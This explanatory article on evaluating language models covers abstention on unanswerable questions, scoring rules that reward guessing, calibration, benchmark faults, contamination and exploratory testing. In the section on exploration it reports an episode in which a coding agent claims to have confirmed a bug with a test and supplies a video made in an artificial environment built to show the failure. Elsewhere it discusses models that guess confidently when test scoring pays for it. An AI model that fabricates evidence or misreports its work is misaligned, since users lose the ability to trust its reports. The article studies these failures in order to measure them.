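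| Model | Abstains on unanswerable problems | With the intervention | Right on answerable problems | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 61% | 62% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 74% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 78% | 67% | 65% |

The last two columns show that the models lost only one or two percentage points on answerable problems. If the system had merely made them more likely to give up on any problem, they would have given up on many of these too. So the activations carry a usable signal that these models mostly fail to act on.

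### Nonsense questions for newer models

The most recent broad results on unanswerable questions come from Peter Gostev's BullshitBench, a test described by Arena, a site that compares AI models. Its 100 questions combine real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics in ways that make no sense. Three language models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition, or acceptance of the nonsense.

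Across 88 models and settings, mostly from 2025 and early 2026, the rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest. Qwen 3.5, an open model from Alibaba, reached 78%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro 48%, and DeepSeek V3.2 13%. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help and made results worse in several families, which extends the finding about reasoning to newer and larger models. Larger models tended to do better, unlike in AbstentionBench, though there were large exceptions. Among Claude models, the rate rose from 43% for Opus 4.1 to 91% for Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that developers can train models to push back.

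Arena describes no answerable control questions, so part of a high score could reflect a general readiness to object. Users who ask odd but sensible questions would need to know how often Sonnet 4.6 rejects them. Sonnet 4.6 is also one of the three judges, and the judges agree on only about 80% of replies. Neither problem could plausibly account for a gap between 91% and 13%. Smaller gaps are less reliable, since a score of 48 out of 100 has a 95% Wilson interval from 38% to 58%.

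### Why guessing pays

For questions that do have answers, the scoring rule determines whether it can make sense to abstain. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Guessing can therefore earn a point and never scores lower than abstaining, so the best strategy is never to abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but perhaps less than for a fair answer containing invented facts.

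Kalai and colleagues argue that language models go on inventing facts after post-training because the usual tests give no credit for admitting ignorance, while a guess might be right. The inventions begin in pretraining, because some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's, so a model that has never met the date can only guess. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of the share that never appear. If 20% appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to say it doesn't know, but developers who want high scores on the usual tests have a reason not to.

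The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, state it in the prompt, and score as follows:

- right answer: +1
- "I don't know": 0
- wrong answer: −*t*/(1 − *t*)

If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is worthwhile when its expected score is positive. Multiplying this condition by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*, so with this penalty answering is worthwhile exactly when the model's confidence is above *t*.

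At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.) Suppose two models each face 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Score at *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50 − 150 = −100 |
| Abstainer | 45 | 10 | 45 | 45% | 45 − 30 = +15 |

The guesser has higher accuracy because it got five more answers right, but it also got forty more wrong. The abstainer scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than an eighth of a point, so preferring it doesn't require a penalty as high as 3. Someone who only wants ideas and can easily check the answers might still reasonably choose the guesser.

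Stating the confidence threshold matters because "answer only if you're sure" can lead one model to answer at 60% confidence and another only at 95%. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, the test partly measures which model's threshold happens to fit the scoring rule. Using only a chat window, a tester can ask the same questions with stated thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, and see whether the model answers fewer of them, and gets a larger share of those right, as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration.

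Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives that the usual scoring causes models to invent answers, but they didn't train one model under each scoring rule and compare them. The decline in abstention during the last stage of Tülu's training is consistent with their claim. Telling a model to answer only if it knows is not enough on its own to prevent invention. When Kalai and colleagues gave the open model DeepSeek-V3 that instruction and asked for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates in three tries.

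### SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, helped make abstention part of factual testing. People wrote its short questions to have one answer each, and a language model marks replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In 2025, Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a smaller set with corrected answers. SimpleQA also suggests subtracting a penalty for wrong answers, and AA-Omniscience uses such a penalty.

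Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built AA-Omniscience from 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system drew the questions from authoritative publications, removed ambiguous ones, and kept those that leading models found hard. Models answer without web search. The prompt tells them to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. With *c* correct answers, *p* partly correct ones, *i* incorrect ones and *a* abstentions,

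net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, which is Kalai's rule with a threshold of 50%. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't get right:

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and a model that answered nothing would have come fourth. Within weeks Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 13, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported, mainly because it knew more. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition, puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. This edition leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores,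 so models have probably improved more than the scores show.

The published figures make it possible to work out roughly how often some of the models were right and wrong:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate | Right answers as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2025 edition* | | | | | |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 5 | 49% | 54% |
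| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | −6 | 26% | 42% |
| *2026 edition* | | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 54 | 11% | 93% |

Fable 5.1 knows more of the answers than Carbon, but it also gives more than four times as many wrong answers because it tends to guess where Carbon abstains. If each wrong answer lost the model three points and both models responded as they did in this test, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2. Fable might well answer less often if the prompt stated that penalty, but the test can't show whether it would.

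A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs the last column, and the hallucination rate is a poor guide to it. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a far lower hallucination rate than GPT-5, yet a definite answer from either was wrong more often than right. Haiku abstained on most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, but it answered so few correctly that its errors still outnumbered its correct answers. A model that always abstains has a hallucination rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the 2026 edition, 4%, but it isn't among the top three for net score, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

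These percentages don't apply to everyday questions, because Artificial Analysis deliberately chose hard ones. Contamination doesn't seem to be a problem so far, because scores on the published and secret questions were nearly identical across 86 models.

Kalai and colleagues wanted the rankings that developers already care about to reward models for declining to answer when unsure, and the test has also moved some way towards that. According to Sebastian Raschka, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now counts for 10% of the company's general Intelligence Index, and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%. At those weights, a model with Carbon's results would raise its score by answering one more question only if it were at least 58% sure of the answer.

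### Measuring stated confidence

A stated probability, such as "I'm 80% sure", falls between a definite answer and "I don't know". Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that a suitably prompted model could estimate the probability that its answer was correct, and that larger models' estimates were better calibrated.

Calibration error measures the mismatch directly. The tester groups answers by stated confidence, takes the difference between the confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the differences, weighting each group by its size. The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the average of

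(stated confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures. Suppose three models answer 100 questions and each gets 60 right. The first always claims to be 60% sure. The second is 90% sure of 50 answers, 40 of them right, and 50% sure of the other 50, of which 20 are right. The third is always 100% sure.

| Model | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC | Score at *t* = 0.75 |
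|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% sure | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% or 50% sure | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 | +10 |
| Always 100% sure | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −60 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in finding its errors. The second model's confidence is ten percentage points too high in both groups, but it separates good answers from bad ones, which AUC measures. The Brier score reflects both calibration and this separation, and it is better for the second model.

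The last column gives each model's score if it abstains whenever its confidence is below the threshold. The first model would never answer. The second would answer only the 50 questions it is 90% sure of and earn 40 − 30 = 10 points. Confidence that is too high but rises and falls with accuracy is more useful to a tester than confidence that is right only on average, because a constant excess is easy to correct.

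### Predicting success before trying

A model usually states its confidence after it has answered. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success beforehand, using programming tasks that a computer could mark. They first gave 1,140 short tasks to models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, and collected the predictions separately from the attempts. Every model overestimated how often it would succeed, but most could tell the tasks they would solve from the ones they wouldn't somewhat better than chance. Newer and stronger models were no better at this in the Llama and GPT families, though the Claude models appeared to be improving.

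Next they tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine offers of work in a row, with the results of earlier offers kept in the prompt. It earned a dollar for success, lost a dollar for failure, and got nothing for declining. These stakes again set the threshold for accepting at a 50% chance of success. The researchers chose tasks on which the model had an even chance of success, so accepting everything, or accepting at random, would earn nothing on average. A model with perfect foresight would accept half the offers and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

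Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted too many offers at first, but by the fifth it was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every offer and roughly broke even. The Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved most. They hardly got better at predicting which tasks they would fail, but they became more selective and so began to use the modest ability they already had. After failing about half of the tasks they had attempted, all the models still predicted success more than half the time.

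The models' choices were close to optimal given their own predictions, so the losses came from predictions that were too high. This is a problem for using Kalai's rule as an instruction. If a model estimates an 80% chance of being right when the real chance is 60%, it will answer at a threshold of 75% and lose points on average, even though it follows the instruction. Stating the penalty can stop deliberate guessing, but overconfidence has to be trained away or corrected from outside the model.

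The third experiment used 499 longer tasks from real software projects. After each step, the model estimated its chance of finishing successfully. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the work went on, but all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

In the first two experiments the researchers had to switch reasoning off, because a model that can reason privately may solve a short task before predicting whether it can. Current products normally leave reasoning on. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the tasks involved programming, so the degree of overconfidence may differ for factual questions and for models released since.

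### How far to rely on asking

When a model says "I don't know", it is usually worth believing, since most abstentions in AbstentionBench were appropriate. This doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, because rewording the question might bring it out. A definite answer is much weaker evidence that the model knows, or even that the question makes sense, and how much weaker depends on the model. On hard questions where models were allowed to abstain, Gemini 4 Carbon's definite answers were right about nine times in ten, and GPT-5's were right less than half the time. Readers trust a confident tone whether or not the model has grounds for it, so they can't use tone to tell which answers are reliable.

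Asking a model the same question several times in fresh conversations is often a better test than asking whether it is sure. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same person in three tries, which shows that it was guessing. Matching answers are weaker evidence that the model knows the answer, since it can repeat the same mistake.

Stated percentages become useful once the tester has checked them against known answers. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence for each of 30 answers and 21 are right. The 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 52% to 83%, so the stated 90% is too high, and the tester can treat it as roughly 70%. This correction holds only for similar questions. A model that is well calibrated on capital cities may be badly overconfident about medieval charters, so each new subject needs its own set of questions with known answers, plus a few that have no answer.

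## What fixed tests miss, and how exploration can improve them

A set of questions with known answers shows how often a model gets those questions wrong, but it can't reveal kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to test for. The questions can also be flawed. Hands-on probing can help with both, as long as testers check the faults they find before drawing conclusions about how common those faults are.

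### What exploration finds

The programmer Dan Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes asking OpenAI's coding agent Codex in 2025 which change to a program, within a given range of dates, had introduced a bug. Codex first named a change from outside the range, then one or two others that plainly weren't responsible, and then a plausible one, which it said it had confirmed with a test. Luu asked for a video of the bug in the full program. Codex replied that it lacked permission to make one, but it supplied a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. When Luu tried the same steps by hand, the bug didn't behave as the video showed. Codex had built an artificial browser environment designed to produce the failure.

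A fixed test of bug-finding would have marked Codex's first answer wrong and ended there. Luu discovered the fabricated evidence because each request followed up on the previous reply. Anyone can now write a fixed test for fabricated evidence, but somebody had to come across a case first. The story doesn't show how often such fabrication happens.

Luu's preference for new questions comes from a decade at Centaur, a small company that designed processors. About a thousand machines there tested the designs around the clock. Roughly 80% of them generated and ran new tests, and the rest repeated old ones. Any test that found a bug stayed in the old set for good. Luu reasons that a thousand different tests are more likely to find an unknown bug than one test run a thousand times. Repeating the old tests shows whether a known bug has come back. A fixed set of questions for a language model works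 like Centaur's old tests, and exploration can supply new questions.

Exploration also lets people test models on their own work. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, argues in *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, on his blog One Useful Thing, that the few robust benchmarks cover maths, science, reasoning and coding, so they offer little to anyone who wants help with writing or business advice. He asked several models to rate the prospects of a company that delivers guacamole by drone, ten times each. Each model gave fairly consistent ratings, but the ratings differed widely between models. The question would make a poor benchmark item because it has no agreed answer, but a firm that takes advice from one of these models would still want to know that it rates ideas three or four points out of ten higher than another does.

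Mollick thinks impressions are enough for an individual's daily use, but he thinks organisations need repeated trials on realistic tasks, with experts marking the results. Impressions may not be enough for individuals either. The programmers in METR's first experiment used AI on their own projects and still misjudged whether it saved them time.

Luu gives an example of how misleading a quick impression can be. Colleagues had recommended "caveman mode", a set of instructions that makes a model write in clipped phrases to save money. On a task of speeding up some code, the saving was 48% after one run, 69% after two and 26% after 50. On two other tasks, the finished programs were probably worse with caveman mode. Luu also found that repeated runs of one model at one setting typically varied by more than the gap between the best and worst averages among all the GPT settings first tested on the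 speed task. Someone who tries two models once each could therefore conclude that either one is better.

### Whose preferences a benchmark reflects

In their survey on vibe-testing, Itzhak and colleagues also asked whether a model had ever felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Of the 51 respondents, 86% said yes. The respondents were volunteers from social media, and their answers don't show whether the scores or their impressions were wrong.

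The researchers then gathered 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news articles and videos. They used language models to extract the individual tests and checked the results by hand. They concluded that people who vibe-test decide for themselves what to ask and what counts as a good answer. In a benchmark, both are fixed in advance and are the same for everyone.

To find out whether this matters, they took 100 short programming problems from a standard benchmark and invented four users, ranging from a beginner to an advanced developer. A language model rewrote each problem as each user might phrase it. As a control, they also made neutral rewrites, which changed the wording but added nothing about the user. Other language models then compared pairs of answers from each user's point of view. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won. Otherwise, the judges weighed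 qualities such as clarity and how well the answer suited the user's work. The table shows how often the first model in each pair won, for two of the four users.

| Models | User | Original prompt | Neutral rewrite | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B | Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| | Advanced | 91% | 93% | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o | Beginner | 9% | 8% | 94% |
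| | Advanced | 88% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro against Gemma 3 4B | Beginner | 48% | 44% | 93% |
| | Advanced | 66% | 69% | 70% |

Each row uses the same judging criteria, so the jump from 3% to 77% comes from the prompt. Both users' original prompts are identical, so the difference between the beginner's 3% and the advanced developer's 91% comes from the criteria. The researchers read some of the answers and found that GPT-5.1 tends to give a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, explains at length like a tutor. The long explanation suits a beginner who pastes in a bare problem. GPT-5.1 did far better once the prompt described a beginner, so which of its two results matters depends on whether users introduce themselves.

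The reversals are less certain than the table makes them look. In both comparisons involving GPT-5.1, that model also wrote the personalised prompts and was one of the judges. When a Qwen model wrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 didn't judge, GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner against GPT-OSS-20B rose from 4% to 40%, which is a large shift but no longer a reversal. The comparison between Gemini and Gemma is cleaner because neither model wrote prompts or judged, and there a near tie became a clear preference. The shift was much weaker for two Qwen models of different sizes.

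The users were also imaginary. Six graduate students checked 32 of the judgements. They agreed with the judges 89% of the time on the original prompts, but their results for the personalised prompts, which covered only eight comparisons, were inconclusive. So the evidence from people is weakest for the prompts that changed the preferences. The pattern also held when the researchers ignored whether the code worked, which means it mostly concerns explanation and style and provides little evidence of what the models know.

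### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. A model has to repair a program, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, although experts had already screened the whole set in 2024. One hidden test requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.

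The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, and the rate for the whole set is probably lower. That is still about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that failed all of those and solved the rest would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Most of the remaining room for improvement was in problems that a good programmer might fail.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, in its place, but withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some faults lower scores, but tests that check too little raise them by letting incomplete repairs pass. The best models had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

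FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians, has had the same trouble. According to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update of 12 June 2026 corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the collection. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores were then higher across the board, but the ranking of the models was similar. The faults therefore had little effect on comparisons between models, but they often misled anyone who took a failed problem as a limit of what models could do.

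### Leaked questions

Contamination can affect a test set even if none of its questions are faulty. SWE-bench Verified draws on public software projects, whose repairs are also public. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original repair, or specific details of the problem, for some tasks. Opus quoted a programmer's comment from the old code word for word.

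The company first noticed the leak because of the faulty questions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the version of the software that introduced the setting. Testers can check for leaks deliberately by including a few questions that nobody could answer from the information given. If a model gets them right, it has probably seen the answers.

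Questions that a tester makes up during a session mostly avoid this problem until the tester publishes them.

### One model, two scores

Even when a test's questions are sound and private, the score can depend on how the tester runs the model. In ARC-AGI-3, an AI agent has to explore unfamiliar games and work out their rules and goals without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). ARC Prize reported two results for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). With the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000. With a set-up that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9% for $19,000.

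Both figures are correct. The standard set-up treats every company's model alike, so its figure is the one to use for comparisons. The other figure shows what Astra can do with support designed for it, which is closer to what a customer might get. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard set-up. When both models use the standard set-up, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

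Hands-on testers face the same problem on a smaller scale when they compare a chatbot that has memory and search switched on to one that has neither.

### Measuring the wrong thing

A test can have correct, secret questions and a fair set-up and still not measure what its users care about. Mollick gives the example of MMLU-Pro, a popular benchmark that includes a question about the place named in the title of a 1979 live album by Cheap Trick, and he has no idea what anyone learns from a right answer to it.

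While debugging real programs, Luu found that Claude Opus 4.8 made up bad explanations much more often than GPT-5.5 did, and the handful of people Luu asked had noticed the same. Yet two benchmarks that seem to measure this tendency put Opus well ahead. On one, Opus detected false information 95% of the time, while the GPT models ranked near the bottom. Luu suspects that spotting a false statement in a question is a different skill from not inventing a cause for a bug, but says a small sample or poor use of Opus could also explain the mismatch. Determining which explanation is right would take an expensive experiment.

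The disagreement between the scores and the impressions is useful because it suggests a specific test, which is to measure how often each model names the wrong cause for a bug whose cause the tester already knows. Neither the scores nor the impressions should automatically be trusted over the other.

### Turning an impression into a test

For several years the software developer Simon Willison has asked each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle by writing the code for the image. He calls the benchmark "deeply unscientific". The test is now so famous that people suspect AI companies of training their models on it. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, replied that he would catch them by asking for other creatures on other vehicles, because those drawings would be notably worse.

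Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, carried out that check systematically. He combined eight animals with six vehicles and had each of seven models draw all 48 combinations three times, for 1,008 images in total. Another model rated each image from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and the action. Pelicans ranked sixth of eight animals, bicycles fifth of six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of 48 combinations.

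Pelicans may be hard to draw, so Castillo also estimated how much better each company's model did on pelicans, on bicycles and on the two together than the difficulty of the drawing predicted. Of these 21 comparisons, one was statistically significant at the 5% level, about what chance alone would produce, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. While looking through the images beforehand, Castillo had thought one pelican by the model GLM-5.2 was slightly better than the rest. That model did have the largest estimated advantage on pelicans and bicycles together, 0.35 points, but this could have been due to chance.

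The other drawings also explained why all 21 pelicans on bicycles face right, which looks suspicious on its own. Across all the drawings, 81% of those with bicycles and 78% of those with pelicans face right. No other combination is unanimous, but two reached 20 out of 21.

The experiment could have missed a modest effect, since its margins of error averaged about 0.6 points. It also measured each company's advantage against the average of the seven, so if all of them had trained on pelicans equally, these comparisons would not reveal it. The only evidence against that is the pelicans' low overall ranking, which might just reflect how hard they are to draw. All the ratings came from a single model, and Castillo didn't check whether it would give the same ratings twice. Still, the experiment cost about $80 and supports a far more definite conclusion than years of single drawings. Willison (2026)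 wrote that his own spot checks had never been nearly as thorough.

### A suspected gap, worked through

The same approach works for factual knowledge. Suppose a tester asks a model seven questions on each of ten historical subjects. The model gets about 20% of the answers wrong overall, but four out of seven wrong on nineteenth-century South American presidents. This apparent gap could be due to chance. If the model were wrong 20% of the time on every subject, it would get at least four answers wrong on at least one of the ten subjects in 29% of such tests.

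The tester should first examine the four errors, while still free to ask anything. In this invented case, all four questions were about when a president took office. Two of the presidents served more than once, so those questions were faulty, and the model may have given the right year for a different term. Hardly anyone reads about the other two, so perhaps the model is weak on obscure politicians everywhere.

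The tester uses these findings to write down a hypothesis before asking the model anything else. The hypothesis is that, with web search off, this model gives the right year of taking office less often for nineteenth-century South American presidents who served once than for European prime ministers of the same period who served once and whose Wikipedia pages get as many visits. It specifies the model, the setting and the comparison, and it could turn out to be false.

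To prepare new questions, the tester next lists all the presidents who qualify, removes any already asked about, draws 60 at random, and pairs each with a prime minister from the same decade whose page gets a similar number of visits. By Miller's formula, about 51 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as 80% versus 55%. The tester asks about each person in two wordings, twice per wording, in a new conversation every time. That makes 480 answers, but the error bar should be based on the 120 people, because the four answers about each person aren't independent.

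The tester also settles the marking in advance. Only the exact year counts as right, and "I don't know" goes in a separate column. A friend then marks the answers in random order, seeing only the year the model gave and the correct year. Without the names, the friend can't go easier on one group. The comparison could come out in several ways:

| Presidents | Prime ministers | Most likely explanation |
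|---|---|---|
| 58% right | 79% right | The model has a gap on these presidents |
| 60% right | 62% right | It is weak on obscure politicians in general |
| 80% right | 79% right | The early errors came from bad luck or faulty questions |
| 38% with one wording, 78% with the other | 79% with both | It has many of the facts, but one wording fails to bring them out |

If scores for individual people have a standard deviation of 40 points, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points. The first result would then put the gap between 7 and 35 points. The second would make a gap larger than about 16 points unlikely, but wouldn't rule out a smaller one.

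The tester should report all 480 answers and mention that the suspicion came from a search through ten subjects. The score excludes the first seven questions because they prompted the test. If the tester followed up all ten subjects this way and none had a real gap, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be about 40%, so the tester would need the correction that Castillo used.

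Even a clear gap would only concern the years in which certain presidents took office, and wouldn't show that the model is ignorant of South American history. The tester might go back to exploring, notice that the model does better in Spanish, and make that the next hypothesis. The 120 questions are worth keeping, unpublished, to try on the model's successor, much as Centaur kept the tests that had found bugs.

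### Letting models do the exploring

Exploration takes hours, and researchers have begun to use other models to do it. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) described a system in which one model invents tasks for another and looks for surprising successes and failures. OpenAI used a narrower version to look for leaks in SWE-bench Verified. For each problem, GPT-5 received the description, the fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it remembered. GPT-5 could change its approach after every reply, as a person would. A judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained.

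GPT-5 had been given the answer, so it could have revealed it, as the questioners of Clever Hans did. The company therefore had a second judge check each strong case for hints, and people reviewed the examples it published. Such checks matter because 500 problems, three models and 15 turns produce 22,500 replies to judge. If the judge wrongly reported a leak in one reply out of a thousand, it would report about 22 leaks even if there were none.

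False alarms also make up a larger share of reported failures when real failures are rare. Suppose an automated explorer gives a model 1,000 tasks and the model fails 50. If the scoring model catches 90% of the failures and wrongly fails 5% of the good answers, it will report 45 real failures and about 48 false ones, so about half of the reports are wrong. If a second check of those reports has the same error rates and errs independently, about 40 real failures and two false ones remain.

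Luu, who uses agents to look for software bugs, found that having independent agents recheck each reported bug substantially reduced false alarms. Luu also found that agents told to take different points of view did better than repeated copies. As of June 2026, Luu found models poor at deciding how to vary their tests, so an automated explorer may ask thousands of questions without trying some obvious kinds.

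Audits of benchmarks give some idea of how much an automated search misses. In SWE-bench Pro, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI's investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while software engineers judged 249 broken. If the engineers were right, the agents missed at least 49 of the 249 broken tasks. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the faults there remain uncounted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure a month later was 42%, although the review may have continued in the meantime.

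Anyone who relies on an automated explorer can estimate both kinds of error by grading a random sample of its results by hand. The sample has to include tasks the explorer recorded as passes, because any failures it missed are among them.
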